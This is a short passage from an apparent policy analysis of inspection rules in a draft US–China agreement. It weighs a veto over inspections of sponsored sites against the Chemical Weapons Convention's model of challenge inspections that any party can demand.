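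An agreement can prepare for that case only through its inspection rules. Under the longer draft, the United States or China could protect a site it sponsored by refusing to approve an inspection. Letting any party demand an inspection, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would remove that veto, but the two powers may well refuse to sign an agreement that doesn't give them one.
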